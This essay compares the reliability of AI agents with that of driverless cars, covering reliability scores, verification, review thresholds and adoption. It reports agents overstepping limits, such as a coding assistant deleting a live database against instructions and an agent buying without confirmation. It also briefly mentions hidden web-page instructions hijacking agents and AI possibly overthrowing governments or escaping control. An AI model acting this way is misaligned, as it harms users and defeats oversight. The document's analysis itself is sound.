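Agents do have rare, serious failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score improved only slightly. Most handled simulated technical faults well, but many still had trouble when the researchers reworded an instruction.

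The improvement is small partly because of how the score is defined. One component measures consistency across repeated runs of the same task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs therefore scores 1, while a more useful version that succeeds in three of the five scores only 0.04. The overall score also leaves out rule violations, such as unauthorized changes to a booking, which the newest models commit much less often.

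Christiano argued that driving depends unusually on vigilance, since most minutes are easy and the driver's main job is to avoid a mistake in the rare moments that aren't. Programmers can test their code and think it over before anyone uses it, so he saw little reason to expect reliability to hold back software as much as it held back cars, though he didn't deny that agents would fail. Karpathy told Patel that failures in production code can do as much harm as failures in driving, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions. But he exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which people accept what the model writes. Both can be right, because a bug in a payment system can do far more harm than one in a weekend project.

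The wait therefore depends on how many nines a job needs. At recent rates, the half-life model implies that each nine takes 15 to 23 months, close to the roughly two years that Karpathy's recollections suggest for Tesla. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would need one more nine to reach 99 percent and five more to fail only once in a million tasks, which would take about 6 to 10 years. A decade is a reasonable estimate for work that must be as reliable as driving, but much too long for work in which one failure in 100 is acceptable. These figures depend on the trend continuing, and the model's predictions for GPT-5 were already too optimistic.

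### What happened in 2026

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In late December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" that month. By February he thought they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He described an agent finishing in 30 minutes what would have been a weekend project three months earlier. In May, after making these statements, he joined Anthropic, which sells one of these agents.

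His forecast was about agents that could replace an employee, so the reversal doesn't refute it. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work* notes that he still thought agents needed human direction, judgment and oversight. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarizes a later interview in which he called himself a bottleneck because he had to understand what his agents should build and why. But anyone who had taken the decade as a forecast for programming tools would have been badly wrong.

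In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the proof was 17.4 million lines long until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No person could have reviewed the long version line by line, but people only had to make sure that the theorem was stated correctly and trust the computer to check the proof.

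Agents can also complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Yet on the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's work falls short of a professional's in nearly three in five projects.

### Does ease of checking explain the pattern?

If an agent gets a task right half the time and a computer catches every bad result, the agent can keep trying until it passes. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.5 to the 10th power, or about one in 1,000, so each additional nine of reliability takes only 3.3 more attempts. In the long-tail model of driving with a = 0.5, each additional nine required 100 times as many miles.

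Retrying is less useful if the agent fails some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. Real checks also let some bad work through. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the check passes all good work and a fraction f of bad work, the share of accepted work that is bad is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

If half of the agent's attempts are correct (p = 0.5) and the check passes 1 percent of bad work (f = 0.01), about 1 percent of accepted work is bad, however often the agent retries. Raising the share of good work from 99 to 99.9 percent this way requires a check that misses a tenth as many errors. The long tail now consists of errors that nobody thought to test for. METR's maintainers found many of these when they rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

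Ease of checking explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 4 to 41 percent in 2026, although the work it includes, such as architecture and graphic design, became no easier to check. OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, even though a computer can test at least some of that work. Agents also seem to do better on familiar work. Karpathy found in 2025 that they were very good at standard code that appears often on the internet but poor at an unusual project of his own.

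Benchmarks also distort the evidence because they mostly cover work that is easy to check, which is the kind in which agents improve fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. For example, it is easy to score how well a model sorts legal requests by area of law, but reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a good court filing.

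### Other differences between cars and agents

| Difference | Agents compared with cars | Likely effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Usually lower, but very high for some software | Shorter for most work |
| Ability to retry | An agent can redo a draft, but a car can't undo a collision | Shorter |
| Physical hardware | Agents need computing power but no new vehicle | Shorter |
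| Regulation | Most office work needs no permit, though medicine and finance have strict rules | Shorter outside regulated fields |
| Speed of copying | A new version can run everywhere at once, along with its faults | Faster spread after the first success |
| Open-ended tasks | Driving is one job, and office work is thousands | Longer |
| Adversaries | Attackers can look for inputs that make an agent misbehave | Longer |
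| Building successors | Agents already help to develop better agents | Shorter, possibly by a lot |

Karpathy conceded to Patel that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. But people still take time to change how they work, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for expecting deployment to lag capability by years or decades. They cite an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In October 2026, Karpathy guessed that 20 million people used the leading models for complex projects, while one to two billion occasionally used a free chatbot. The driving record shows a similar lag, since Waymo had reached only 15 metropolitan areas seven years after its first regular driverless rides.

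Counting nines of reliability is less informative when an agent faces adversaries, because a fault that would occur by chance once in a million tasks is no longer rare if someone can find it and trigger it at will. Protesters have stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and Karpathy wondered what the equivalent would be for agents. One candidate is an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* did not test deliberate attacks, so even a perfect score on its measures would not rule out this risk.

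Experts disagree most about agents that build their successors. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 percent chance that this process will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Christiano's views have changed considerably since his bets on cars. In 2023 he gave transformative AI roughly a 30 percent chance by July 2033. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

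Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that his framework might stop working after such a break, but he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but still thinks that the models' missing learning abilities limit their productivity in real jobs, which was part of Karpathy's original case. The driving record is little help here because self-driving cars did not speed up the design of better ones.

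### Which lesson applies to which work

| Kind of work | Examples | Lesson from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap errors, easy checking | Formal proofs, prototypes with good tests | Few lessons apply, since a failure costs as little as a crash in simulation |
| Cheap errors, hard checking | Graphic design, summaries of market research | Judge whole jobs, as Aurora did when it counted trouble-free loads |
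| Costly errors, easy checking | Database changes rehearsed on a copy, chip designs | Start in a narrow domain, and look for the long tail in whatever the tests leave out |
| Costly errors, hard checking | Medical treatment, management of a power grid | Expect to need many nines, and expect the best evidence to arrive late |

Even when errors have minor consequences, people can exaggerate how independently an agent worked. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google never defined what counted as human intervention. California's disengagement reports had the same weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan still count the project as evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain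 tasks.

A hospital tool shows what can go wrong when errors are harmful and hard to check. The software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

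People can often change a job so that it moves to a different row of the table. An agent's errors do less harm if it drafts refunds for a person to approve than if it sends the money itself, and a mathematician can make a proof easier to check by writing it in Lean. Driverless vehicle companies made a similar change when they avoided snow and fast roads. Forecasts based on how people do a job today will therefore tend to predict autonomy too late when a company can rearrange the work.

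### When to stop supervising high-stakes work

The analogy with driverless vehicles is closest when a company lets an agent act without review in work where a single error can be disastrous. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that coding assistants spread despite their faults because a person reviewed the output. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable when no one checks its work.

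The more an error costs, the more reliable an agent must be before review stops paying for itself. If reviewing a task costs c, the reviewer catches a share d of the errors and an error costs L, review stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below c/(dL). With a $50 review that catches 80 percent of errors, the threshold is one task in 16 if an error costs $1,000, and one in 160,000 if it costs $10 million. The second threshold requires four more nines of reliability, so the same agent would reach it five to nearly eight years later at the rates above.

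Proving that an agent has reached the stricter threshold would be difficult. By the rule of three, it would have to complete 480,000 tasks without a costly error. Many copies of the agent could attempt that many tasks in a simulated company much faster than a fleet could drive the equivalent distance. But as with simulated traffic, the result would cover only the hazards that someone had built into the simulation.

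The company also loses information when the reviewer leaves, because nobody records the errors that a person would have caught. The company may also keep some people involved where outsiders can't see them. Karpathy said of robotaxis that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them somewhere else. An outsider who hears that an agent works alone should therefore ask how many people are on call and how often the agent contacts them.

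Companies may still not wait until their agents are reliable enough. The calculation assumes that whoever saves the $50 also pays for the error, and a company whose customers bear the loss will stop reviewing too soon. In a later guide, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI systems "are (and should be) external" to them. For driverless vehicles, those limits included permits, insurers and a truck manufacturer that wanted a person in the driver's seat. Experienced Claude Code users need no one else's permission to let every action go through without approval, and they already do so in more than 40 percent of sessions.

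This matters most in AI research, where errors could be very harmful and hard to detect, and which companies are competing to automate. Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. California took away Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but an agent doing research inside an AI company generally has no permit that a regulator could take away.
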